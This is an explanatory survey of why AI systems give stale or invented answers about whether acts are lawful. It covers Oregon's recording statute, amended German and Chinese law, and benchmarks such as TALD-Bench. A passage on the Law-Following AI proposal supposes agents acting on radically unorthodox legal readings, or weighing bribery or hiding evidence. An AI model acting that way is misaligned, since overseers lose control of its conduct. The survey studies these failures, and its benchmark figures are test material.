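# Stale and Hallucinated Legal Knowledge in AI Systems That Judge Whether Acts Are Lawful

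## What an AI needs to know to say whether an act is lawful

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many legal questions, commonly about whether an act is lawful. A model can reason well and still get this wrong, because the law it relies on may be out of date or may never have existed. Legislatures repeal and amend statutes, courts overrule earlier decisions, and models sometimes cite cases that no court decided. Most of the research on these failures concerns the law of the United States, Germany, China and India.

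### A secret recording in Oregon

An employee in Portland, Oregon, asks a chatbot whether it is lawful to secretly record a conversation with a manager in a café. It is not, because Section 165.540 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute* makes it a crime to capture any part of a face-to-face conversation with a device without having "specifically informed" everyone taking part. The maximum penalty is 364 days in jail and a $6,250 fine, according to The Hill's *Project Veritas’s challenge to Oregon secret recording law turned away*.

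That "no" is only as good as five things underneath it:

1. The rule exists.
2. Its content is what the answer claims.
3. It was in force on the date of the act.
4. It binds in the place where the act happens.
5. No controlling authority contradicts it, meaning no statute or decision that the court hearing the matter must follow.

It is easy to check whether a section exists here, because the legislature publishes the code online. But a plausible section number is weak evidence that a law is in force. The same chapter contains long runs of section numbers, such as 165.125 and 165.130, whose only remaining text is a note that they were repealed in 1971.

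Getting the content of the law right takes more care. The section requires notice, not consent, so an employee who announces the recorder commits no offense under it even if the manager objects. OregonLaws' *Obtaining contents of communications*, a third-party page about the section, carries a news summary that wrongly describes it as a rule about consent. The ban is also narrower than it seems. Someone taking part in a phone call may record it without telling anyone, and there is an exception for telephone subscribers and their families in their own homes. The answer would probably change if the conversation took place in the employee's kitchen instead of the café.

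The date matters because the legislature keeps changing the section. The section also forbids passing on a recording that someone else made secretly, but the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2129* (2023) added an exception for people who had no part in making the recording, provided that it deals with a matter of public concern. The change applies only to conduct on or after the bill's effective date, which LegiScan's *OR HB2129* (2023) lists as January 1, 2024. If a blogger posted such a recording on December 31, 2023, an AI judging that post needs the older text, even though the new text would apply to a post made the next morning.

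The statute itself applies in Oregon. Washington, across the Columbia River from Portland, has its own recording law. Courts make it harder to tell where the law applies and whether anything contradicts it.

### Statutes, precedents and the ladder of courts

A statute is a rule that a legislature has enacted. Courts decide what its words mean for particular facts and, in the United States, whether the Constitution allows it. A decision that guides later courts is a precedent. In common-law countries such as the United States and India, a precedent from a higher court binds the courts below it. Courts in Germany and China rely more on codes and statutes, and most of their decisions bind only the parties.

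The only binding part of a court's decision is the holding, which is the legal ruling the court needed to make to decide the case. The same document usually also includes the parties' arguments, some passing remarks and perhaps a dissent by a judge who was outvoted, none of which is law, even when it is confidently worded.

In the federal system, district courts hold trials, courts of appeals review their decisions within a region called a circuit, and the Supreme Court is the highest court. Each state also has its own court system, and the state's highest court is the final authority on what that state's law means.

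Project Veritas, a conservative activist group that does undercover journalism, sued in 2020, arguing that Oregon's recording law violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) reprints the rulings that followed. A district judge dismissed the suit. On July 3, 2023, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Oregon and other western states, reversed the dismissal and declared the law invalid. In March 2024, the circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order, which appears in FindLaw's *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, vacated the 2023 opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. Eleven judges reheard the case, and the court upheld the law on January 7, 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on October 6, 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Justices Decline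 to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law* (2025).

The court held in 2025 that the ban does not single out viewpoints or whole topics, so it has to pass only the more lenient of two constitutional tests, and that it passes. Project Veritas had argued the opposite, and Judge Kenneth Lee dissented.

That ruling binds the federal district courts in the Ninth Circuit. Project Veritas told the Supreme Court that journalists in Iowa and Kansas may record freely under the decisions of other appeals courts. Even if that is right, those decisions bind no court in Oregon. A prosecutor would bring this misdemeanor in an Oregon state court, and state courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on constitutional questions, although they usually give its opinions weight. The controlling authority for state courts is the statute, which no court above them has struck down.

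### How a language model holds the law

A language model has no shelf of statutes inside it. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, describe it as a function from text to text. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and builds its reply one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution:

Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model computes the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. To set those probabilities, developers train the model on a body of text approaching the size of the internet, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit the text. After training, the model retains the Oregon statute as a set of patterns, to which the official text, news stories, law-firm blogs and forum arguments may all have contributed. Next-token prediction does not itself mark the official text as more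 authoritative than a garbled account of it, or a 2024 ruling as superseding a 2023 one.

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's replies are. Dahl and colleagues ran their tests mostly at temperature zero, where the model should always return its most probable reply. They still got false statements of law, so randomness is not the root cause.

They also point out that a reply can conflict with the prompt, with the training text or with the facts of the world, and that these are separate failures. The distinction matters for out-of-date law because a reply can match the training text and still be wrong about current law. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. The training text of a model with a cutoff in autumn 2023 could include the Oregon statute and reports that the Ninth Circuit had just invalidated it,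 but nothing about the 2024 order or the 2025 ruling. The model could reproduce those sources faithfully and tell the Portland employee to go ahead.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. This brings in law newer than the model's cutoff, but the documents may still be out of date. A search for the Oregon section can turn up the OregonLaws page, which shows headlines about the 2023 ruling next to the material on the statute. A model that answers from those headlines can cite a source, but its answer will be wrong.

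### Stale law, fabrications and false holdings

An AI that tells the employee to go ahead because of the July 2023 opinion is relying on stale law, a rule that was once valid but no longer governs the act. The opinion was real, and for some months federal courts in the circuit had to take it into account.

A fabricated legal claim, unlike a stale one, was never correct. Dahl and colleagues mention that ChatGPT once produced a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision on same-sex marriage. Ginsburg was in the majority and wrote no dissent.

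A false holding is a ruling wrongly attributed to a real case. For example, an AI might state that the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's recording law in October 2025, when the Court only declined to hear the appeal. Declining to hear an appeal does not decide whether the lower court was correct. A quick check would seem to confirm the AI's answer because the case exists and the date is right.

Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, meaning false statements of law or false claims that a source supports a statement. Usage varies, however, and Dahl and colleagues apply the word to any output inconsistent with the legal facts, which includes stale answers.

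### Settled questions, open questions and ignorance

A legal question is settled when controlling authority now in force answers it for the place and time concerned. It is open when no such authority answers it or when such authorities conflict. Whether the employee may hide a recorder in a café is settled, but what counts as having "specifically informed" the manager is much less so. The statute does not define the phrase, and the 2025 opinion calls the case law on it "sparse at best", because prosecutions are so rare.

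An Oregon appeals court wrote in 1990 of an "unequivocal warning", which suggests that a phone lying in plain view on the table would not be enough notice of a recording. But the statute has an exception for unconcealed devices at private meetings where everyone should have known about the recording, and it may or may not cover a chat over coffee. In 2025, judges disagreed about how to read a 1995 Oregon case. The dissent cited it for the view that the statute bans taping even when the speaker notices the recorder. The majority replied that this was a misreading, since the defendant in that case had received a warning.

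A legal question is open when no statute or ruling answers it, so even a judge with a complete library would face it. A system is ignorant when the answer exists in some statute or ruling but the system does not have it. For example, a model with a cutoff in autumn 2023 is ignorant of the 2025 ruling, but that does not make the question open. The two cases can look identical from the outside because a model may hedge in the same words in both. Searching again can end ignorance, but for an open question it can at most confirm that nobody has answered it.

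Whether a legal question is settled can also change. Between March 2024 and January 2025, no Ninth Circuit decision stood on whether Oregon's ban was constitutional, so the question was open in the federal courts there while the statute remained on the books.

### Who relies on the answer

Lawyers are best placed to catch a bad answer, but they still miss some. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point to hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

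Many people go to court without a lawyer. At least one party represented itself in 27 percent of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019, and in about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases that reach state courts each year. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98 percent of tenants had no lawyer. Lou and Shin argue that standard tests of legal AI are a poor guide to how these people fare with it, because experts have already cleaned up the facts in the test questions. Real users often leave out facts that matter. Someone asking about the Oregon recording has no reason to know that the answer depends on whether the conversation takes place by phone, or in whose home.

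Software may also come to depend on such verdicts. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, and should refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It defines agents as systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. The proposal relies on models to read statutes in ordinary language, keep track of changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases, whereas earlier scholars had imagined programmers translating a few rules into code.

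An agent of this kind has to judge whether an act is lawful before taking it. Asking a human lawyer every time would make it too inefficient, so the proposal depends on AI systems doing most of the legal analysis. O'Keefe and colleagues are optimistic about this, partly because test scores are rising. Yet they cite scores from LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal reasoning tests, on which that year's GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Those figures are now dated, and according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points above the older GPT-3.5 on LegalBench. The proceedings also caution that many legal tests hold only for one jurisdiction, and that users should ask how stable a test is over time. An answer key from late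 2023 could mark the correct answer on Oregon's recording law as wrong.

One question that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open in their proposal is what an agent should do when the law itself is unclear. An agent that relied on its own reading of the legal materials might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and a readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. The agent might also find that the law on some point is "genuinely indeterminate" rather than merely hard to discern.

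They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, since that ties its conduct to a human authority. This approach also has gaps, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. The agent must also disregard its own power to sway the outcome. Whether it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a presidential pardon has no bearing on whether the act is legal. Federal judges already follow a similar rule. When state decisions on a point of state law are inconclusive, they predict how the state's highest court would rule, which lawyers call an "Erie guess". A guess that relied on one justice being easy to bribe would plainly be improper.

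O'Keefe and colleagues also think an agent can accept some risk of acting unlawfully, at least for some laws, but they do not say how much. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many areas of law depend on human notions such as intent, which do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. An agent judging its own conduct can therefore face open questions that a person doing the same thing would not.

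Prediction also needs correct inputs. An agent in Portland that predicted the Ninth Circuit's rulings from the July 2023 opinion would have judged secret recordings lawful throughout 2025. Perfectly current information raises a different concern. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a single district judge's ruling changes the law for every such agent at once. They suggest that panels of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

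## Statutes that have changed since training, or since the act

When a legislature amends a statute, an AI can misjudge an act by applying the old rule where the new one governs (stale law), or by applying the new rule to an act that took place before the change. Both errors are harder to notice than an invented case because the answer cites a real section and a rule that is or was good law.

### An email to a landlord

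On February 10, 2025, a tenant in Germany receives an ordinary notice of termination. He can't find another home, so on February 20 he emails the landlord to object and explains the hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it wasn't a letter signed by hand. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this case as a test question, and the correct answer is that the landlord is wrong. Since January 1, 2025, Section 574b of the German Civil Code has required only "text form", a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, and an email qualifies. Until the end of 2024, the section required a written objection with a handwritten signature, so the landlord would have been right.

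A model whose knowledge ends in autumn 2024 will probably side with the landlord. It can find the right section, correctly explain how writing differs from text form and apply that distinction correctly to the email, and still declare a valid objection invalid. Prior and colleagues found that models rarely signalled uncertainty on such questions, so the model is also unlikely to hedge.

The harm from the stale answer depends on when the tenant asks. If he asks before objecting, he sends a signed letter, which satisfies both the old rule and the new one, and he loses only the postage. If he asks after objecting, he may give up a valid objection. When an amendment tightens a rule, the danger is greater for someone who asks in advance, because the stale answer approves an act that is now invalid or unlawful.

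### What a stated cutoff leaves out

Developers usually publish a model's training cutoff, which is roughly when they stopped collecting training text. Distrusting the model on any act after that date is an obvious precaution but an incomplete one, because users can't tell from the cutoff how well the text covers the final months or how much of it describes the world as it was years before.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) distinguishes a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff for a particular resource, such as Wikipedia or a tax code. The effective cutoff is the date of the version of that resource that the model matches most closely. In the paper's example, a layperson takes tax advice from a model whose reported cutoff is 2023 but whose effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

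To find effective cutoffs, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest value is the one whose wording the model has learned best. The models are old, but their training data was largely open to inspection, so the researchers could look for what caused the effective cutoffs as well as measure them.

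One of them, RedPajama, was trained on data that included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for the versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Part of the reason is that the web crawls that supply most training text pick up old pages along with new ones. A crawl from 2023 contains copies of articles going back to 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ in trivial ways, such as footnote numbering. The developers of another model, Falcon, excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, but copies of its articles came in from other sites.

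Models trained on a dataset called the Pile did not lag. They closely matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, because the dataset's builders had deliberately included that copy three times. A variant of one of these models, trained after the extra copies were removed, had an earlier effective cutoff. This comparison is close to an experiment, and it suggests that the number of copies of each version strongly affects which version a model reproduces.

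Statutes could be affected in the same way. The official site replaces the old text of a section on the day of the amendment, but law-firm articles, forum answers and student notes about the old text stay online unrevised. Court decisions also keep citing the law as it stood when they were written. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7 percent cite law that has since changed; for the Supreme Court the share is 67.1 percent. A model that learns law from judgments therefore learns a good deal of superseded law. The effect on statutes is still an inference, because Cheng and colleagues name legal texts as a resource that changes often but ran their tests on Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

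A stated cutoff can also mislead because a model may know little about the last year or two before it. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered before the events. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find when each model's scores dropped. Scores for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024 and 0.05 afterward. Some of the first decline may reflect caution more than ignorance, since the model refused nearly half the questions about the middle period.

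xAI's Grok-4 showed no such sag. It scored about 1.7 through late 2024, in line with its declared cutoff of November 2024. Asked directly, however, it gave its own cutoff as November 2023, and GPT-OSS-120B put its own at September 2021. Asking the model is thus a worse guide than reading the developer's documentation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions concern news. An amendment to the form of a tenant's objection gets much less coverage than most of the events in the test, so knowledge of recent statutes may be thinner still.

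A stated cutoff can also be too early. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may run up to a few months past the stated date, partly through user feedback that developers collect after the main training. If a statute was amended near the cutoff, a model may therefore have the new text of one section and the old text of another.

Even when a model has learned of a change, its answer to a plain question may not reflect it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. For one group of units that were absorbed, 12 of 16 models gave only the old information in 89 to 100 percent of their answers when the prompt contained no date. The four exceptions, which included Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 6 to 70 percent of their answers, and in 0 to 38 percent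 once the prompt gave a date after the reform. Most of the models that know about the reform would seem up to date only if the question named it. A test that names the amendment will therefore overstate how well a model would answer a tenant who asks about his email without knowing that the law was amended.

### How quickly an answer goes out of date

A simple calculation shows why small rates of change matter. The rate in it is invented. Suppose that every provision has a 4 percent chance of changing in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that an answer resting on n provisions is affected t years after the cutoff is then

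1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿᵗ

For five provisions and 18 months, the exponent is 7.5 and the result is about 26 percent. If the model's effective cutoff is ten months earlier than the stated one, as with GPT-OSS-120B, the actual gap is 28 months and the result rises to about 38 percent.

Thai data suggest how realistic the 26 percent figure is. An earlier benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues used the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3 percent of its citations to the Civil and Commercial Code no longer matched the current text. At that pace, an answer citing five provisions would have about an 8 percent chance of being affected after 18 months. But half of Thai court decisions from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years, which at a steady rate comes to about 19 percent in 18 months. So 26 percent looks too high for a stable civil code but more plausible for the mix of law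 that courts actually cite.

The estimate is pushed upward by assuming that sections change independently and that every amendment changes the rule. Legislatures often amend related sections together, and if changes cluster, a given answer is more likely to be unaffected by any of them. An amendment can also reword a section without changing the rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues have 759 test questions whose cited sections Parliament later amended, and in 331 of them the amendment changed only the wording.

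### A blood sample in March 2017

On March 3, 2017, a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech. An investigating judge is on duty, but the officer believes he can order a blood sample himself and tells a doctor to take one. Was the order lawful?

The order was not lawful. Section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure then required a judge to make the decision unless waiting would endanger the investigation, and nothing prevented a call to the court. On August 24, 2017, a new version took effect that lets the police themselves order blood samples for certain traffic offenses, including drunk driving. Prior and colleagues wrote the question so that anyone who applies the current version will call the order lawful.

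A model can make this mistake even if it knows current law perfectly. Supplying today's text would fix the tenant's case, but that text is what misleads the model in the driver's case. *NitiBench+* includes a real dispute of the second kind. A Thai woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the lump sum due from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the 1999 text of the relevant section did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model reached the court's result when given the 1999 text, but awarded the sister the money when given the current text.

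Thirteen open-weight models scored an average of 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale when they read the current text of an amended section instead of the text in force at the relevant time. All of that loss came from the 428 questions in which the rule itself had changed, where scores fell by an average of 0.45 points. For repealed sections, which have no current text, the loss was 0.79 points. The averages are small partly because the score also rewards reasoning, but the sister's whole claim depended on which version of the law was used.

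Both cases rest on the principle of non-retroactivity. The law in force when the relevant events occurred generally governs them, even if a court hears the case years later. However, a new provision may apply retroactively to fill a gap in the old law or to better protect the parties' rights. A dispute may also span the change, as when two firms sign a contract under the old law and continue performing it under the new. Choosing the right version therefore requires deciding which event counts, as well as checking the dates.

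### TALD-Bench: old contracts and a new code

The largest test of this skill uses a single legal change, China's Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2021 and replaced separate statutes including the Contract Law, the Property Law, the Marriage Law and the Succession Law. For years afterward, Chinese courts still heard disputes about earlier events, such as a guarantee given in 2016 that came to court in 2023.

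*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TALD-Bench, short for temporal applicable-law determination, a benchmark of 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half are old-law cases, in which the court cited the earlier statutes, and half are new-law cases, in which it cited the Code. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. The court's citations are the answer key. Two legally trained team members checked about 1 percent of the processed judgments.

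The scoring formula is strict. Give every candidate provision i a value yᵢ for the version the court applied, or −1 if the court did not apply the provision at all, and let ŷᵢ be the model's choice. Then

score = (number of i with ŷᵢ = yᵢ ≠ −1) ÷ (number of i with yᵢ ≠ −1 or ŷᵢ ≠ −1)

The score is the number of provisions on which the model and the court agree, including the version, divided by the number of provisions that either selected. Suppose a court relied on the old versions of three provisions. A model names two of them, one in the old version and one in the new, and adds an irrelevant fourth provision. It matches the court on one of four provisions and scores 0.25. A model gets no credit for naming both versions of a provision, because the researchers count that as a mistake.

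Running nine models on every judgment would have cost too much, so Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 100 cases from each half and gave all the models the same cases. They repeated this with four samples and averaged the results. The table shows each model with its reasoning mode on or set high. The last column gives the old-law score after the researchers added a short reminder to the instructions.

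| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
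| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |

Every model scored at least 0.70 where the Civil Code applied and below 0.25 where an earlier statute did. The high scores under the Code show that the models can usually identify the relevant provisions, so the low scores under earlier statutes reflect trouble choosing the right version. The types of error confirm this. Huang and colleagues sorted the missed laws, weighting each by 1/K in a case requiring K laws. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of the weighted misses came from citing the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. The reverse mistake never accounted for more than 14 percent. This tendency to apply the latest version of a statute to acts that an earlier one governs is newer-law bias.

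The researchers used two short quizzes to test whether the models had forgotten the old statutes. In the first, a model read one provision and identified whether it came from the Civil Code or from its predecessor. The provisions came from pairs that differ in substance. For instance, the Code lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place, while the old Succession Law gave that right only to descendants of a dead child. The models answered 88 to 100 percent of the 50 questions correctly. The second quiz had 16 questions on which law applies under a stated condition, and all the models scored above 80 percent.

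These results are evidence against plain ignorance, but weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Both quizzes offer two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent, and 80 percent of 16 questions is only about 13. The second quiz also includes an instruction to recall the principles on the temporal effect of law, a step that models seem to skip when they read the facts of a case.

The reminders in the last column of the table test that idea. The weak reminder told the model to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively, but gave no rule for choosing which law applies. The strong reminder added a summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions. The weak reminder more than tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, and the strong one raised Qwen3-80B's score in reasoning mode from 0.028 to 0.512. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less, reaching only 0.156 even with the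 strong reminder. Models answering without reasoning mode mostly gained little, and Qwen3-30B's score in reasoning mode fell from 0.292 to 0.164.

Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases, so some of the gain could come from a general push toward older statutes, which would hurt accuracy on new-law cases. A reminder is useful in practice only if it helps a model tell the two kinds of case apart, so a fair test would include both.

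Without a reminder, more reasoning did not reliably improve scores on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.014 and 0.026 at every level of effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.131 and 0.146. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 with reasoning off to 0.237 at high effort, but Qwen3-30B dropped from 0.292 to 0.020 when it reasoned. Qwen3-30B is a small model, yet with reasoning off it had the best old-law score in the main group. Scores on three general tests of science, academic and programming problems barely predicted old-law scores, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.19. With the reminders, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76, so general ability seems to help once something has directed the model to the question of time. The correlations are rough because each rests on only 10 to 13 model settings.

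Newer models do better on old-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.410 at medium reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323 depending on effort. These scores exceed the 0.25 ceiling for the nine models in the table, but every newer model still scored higher on new-law cases. Some of this progress also came with lower scores on new-law cases. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its old-law score rose from 0.124 to 0.410, while its new-law score fell from 0.788 to 0.682. At maximum effort, its old-law score dropped back to 0.329.

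The even split between old and new cases is also artificial. Most people who ask whether an act is lawful presumably have a recent or planned act in mind, and for them applying the latest law is usually right. It fails in disputes over acts from years ago, which are a large part of what courts deal with.

### Dates, versions and the choice between them

In TALD-Bench, a model must read the facts, date the decisive event, know the versions of the statute and choose one in a single answer. Other tests measure some of these steps separately.

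Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,800 questions on time in Chinese law for *LexKairos*, divided them into nine sub-tasks, and gave them to eight models. Ordinary chronology was easy. GPT-5.4 correctly computed the number of days between two events 98 percent of the time and put four events in order just as reliably. So the failures in TALD-Bench are unlikely to occur because models can't follow dates in a case file.

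Knowledge of when each version of a statute applied was much weaker. One sub-task gives a statute's name and a date, and the model must name the version in force on that date. The best result was about 61 percent, from Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on. Reasoning raised LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal text, from 25 to 47 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 46 to 58, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 60 with or without it. Checking a proposed version is evidently easier than producing one. In a related sub-task, which gives a version and a date and requires only a yes or no on whether the version was in force, reasoning raised GPT-5.4 from 67 to 91 percent and Gemini 3 Flash from 64 to 93.

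About 85 percent of the errors in naming a version had the right statute but the wrong version label. Under the test's rules, a statute's name without a label refers to the original text. GPT-5.4's most common error, at 60 percent of such errors, was to omit a required label, so its answer literally referred to a superseded version. LegalOne-8B's most common error was to add an amendment label when the original text was in force. Li and colleagues interpret this as a difference between cautious omission and confident invention. With reasoning switched on, each model shifted toward the other's kind of error, but wrong labels still made up most of the mistakes.

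Another group of questions requires applying a rule to a case, such as deciding whether the deadline for bringing a claim had passed. GPT-5.4 scored about 60 percent on these questions without reasoning and 70 percent with it. For Qwen3.5-9B, prompts written by legal experts to walk the model through the steps worked roughly as well as free reasoning and produced answers up to 70 percent shorter.

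These figures seem slightly at odds with the high quiz scores that Huang and colleagues report, but the two tests measure different things. Recognizing which of two well-known statutes a passage comes from, when the two differ in substance, is far easier than recalling which of several amendments was in force in a given month. Models can distinguish the versions of the law before and after a famous change such as the Civil Code, but they fail to choose between them. With ordinary amendments, they may not be able to distinguish the versions at all.

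The Korean benchmark *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes 100 questions about legal change that don't require the model to recall anything. Each question summarizes a real judgment and describes how the law later changed. The model then picks, from four options, a combination of dates for the act and the trial under which a court could reach the same result. Guessing would earn 25 percent. Only 8 of the questions concern amended statutes. In 44 the Constitutional Court had struck down a provision, and in 48 the Supreme Court had changed its case law, so the test measures how models handle legal change in general more than how they handle amendments.

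The results are lopsided in the same way. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was right on 60 percent of the questions where the changed law applied and 5 percent of those where the earlier law applied. Llama 3.3 70B scored 62 percent and zero. Scores so far below chance on the earlier-law questions mean that the models were consistently wrong rather than confused, even with the change spelled out for them.

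On the Korean questions, though, more reasoning helped a great deal. At medium effort, GPT-5 reached 50 percent on questions under the earlier law. Gemini 3 Flash went from 20 percent at minimal effort to 72 percent at low effort. A likely reason for the contrast with TALD-Bench is that the Korean question itself includes a reminder that the law has changed and that dates matter. That would fit the Chinese finding that reasoning helps mainly after a hint, although nobody has compared the two tests directly.

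Jung and colleagues also tested whether models recognize when a provision they need is missing. In 279 questions drawn from real consultations, the model received all, some or none of the relevant provisions and had to say what else was required, if anything. When it had only some, accuracy fell with additional reasoning, from 72 to 65 percent for GPT-5 between minimal and low effort. The researchers suspect that the model fills the gap from memory instead of recognizing it. To check this, they put unrelated Chinese legal text before the question, which other work suggests may weaken reliance on memory, and accuracy rose by up to 4.4 percent. Random characters of similar length had almost no effect. If they are right, a model given one section of the current law may fill in the neighboring sections from whatever version it has memorized.

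### How one model can make both errors

The evidence so far seems to conflict. In the Vietnamese results, models stick to the old state of affairs, while in the Chinese and Korean ones they favor the new law. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds another case of models sticking to the old law. It broke articles of law into six parts, such as the person covered, the forbidden action and the sentence, and altered them in 31 ways, for example by widening the scope or removing a condition. It tested whether five models that predict court judgments changed their predictions when the revision required it and kept them when it did not. The models were reliable when the outcome should stay the same and struggled when it should change. Large language models adapted better only where the revision altered the sentence.

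A model would make both errors if it had one default version of each rule and did not adjust it enough to the date of the act. For example, a model whose knowledge of German law ends in November 2024 would apply the law of 2024 to both cases. It would apply the signature rule to the email of February 2025, although the rule had changed by then, and it would let the police decide for themselves about the blood sample of March 2017, although the law did not yet allow that.

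On this account, an amendment passes through three stages. At first it lies beyond the effective cutoff, and the model misjudges acts committed under the new rule. In later models the amendment appears in the training text, but older material outnumbers it, so a model may have learned of the change and still apply the old rule, as many did with the Vietnamese reform of 2025. After some years the new rule dominates the training text, and the model misjudges acts committed under the old one. By 2026 the Chinese Civil Code had been in force for five years and had drawn enormous attention, which would put it in the last stage.

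Researchers have tested only parts of this. They have measured effective cutoffs earlier than the stated ones in several older models, and for Wikipedia articles Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to old copies in the training data. Researchers have also measured the bias toward newer law in two countries. Evidence from Germany is weaker. Prior and colleagues call their own results on a bias toward recent law mixed, since models did significantly worse on older questions only when they searched the web. In experiments, reminders raised scores on old-law cases, but no one tried them on new-law cases.

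*ViAdminShift* conjectures that the amount of text about each version may determine which version a model defaults to, but states that it did not measure training data. Testing this for law would require counting how often each version of a rule occurs in an open training set and comparing the counts with the model's answers.

The reason for the failures in LawShift is also in dispute. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a later test of Taiwanese law, attributes them to outdated concepts from the models' training data. Han and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may match keywords and miss the meaning, because all of them did better when a revision was explicit than when the same change was worded indirectly. A model that did this would mishandle a revised article even if it had never seen the old one.

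What a reminder does inside a model is uncertain too. Huang and colleagues looked at the points in a model's written reasoning where it mentions a statute or a date of effect, and computed the entropy of its next-word probabilities there:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. H is near zero when the model is nearly certain of the next word and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. In all four models tested this way, the reminders raised both the entropy and the score. For Qwen3-30B, the strong reminder raised the entropy from 0.315 to 0.462 and the old-law score from 0.020 to 0.450. The reminders may lead the models to weigh different versions of the law instead of treating the choice as obvious. But for Qwen3-235B, the strong reminder produced higher entropy than the weak one but no higher score, and uncertainty about the next word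 doesn't necessarily mean that a model is considering a second statute. The researchers also raise the possibility that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, contributes to the preference for newer law. They leave that question open because settling it would require intervening in the training.

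## Precedents that have been overruled

When a court overrules an earlier opinion, that opinion stays in the law reports word for word, whereas an amended statute gets new text that replaces the old. Any warning that courts no longer follow the opinion is in some other document.

### How a decision loses its force

The simplest way for a decision to lose its force is reversal on appeal, when a higher court sets aside the judgment in the same case. According to *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), this happens to about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions. The Ninth Circuit's 2023 opinion on Oregon's recording law lost its force in a similar way, when the circuit's judges voted to rehear the case.

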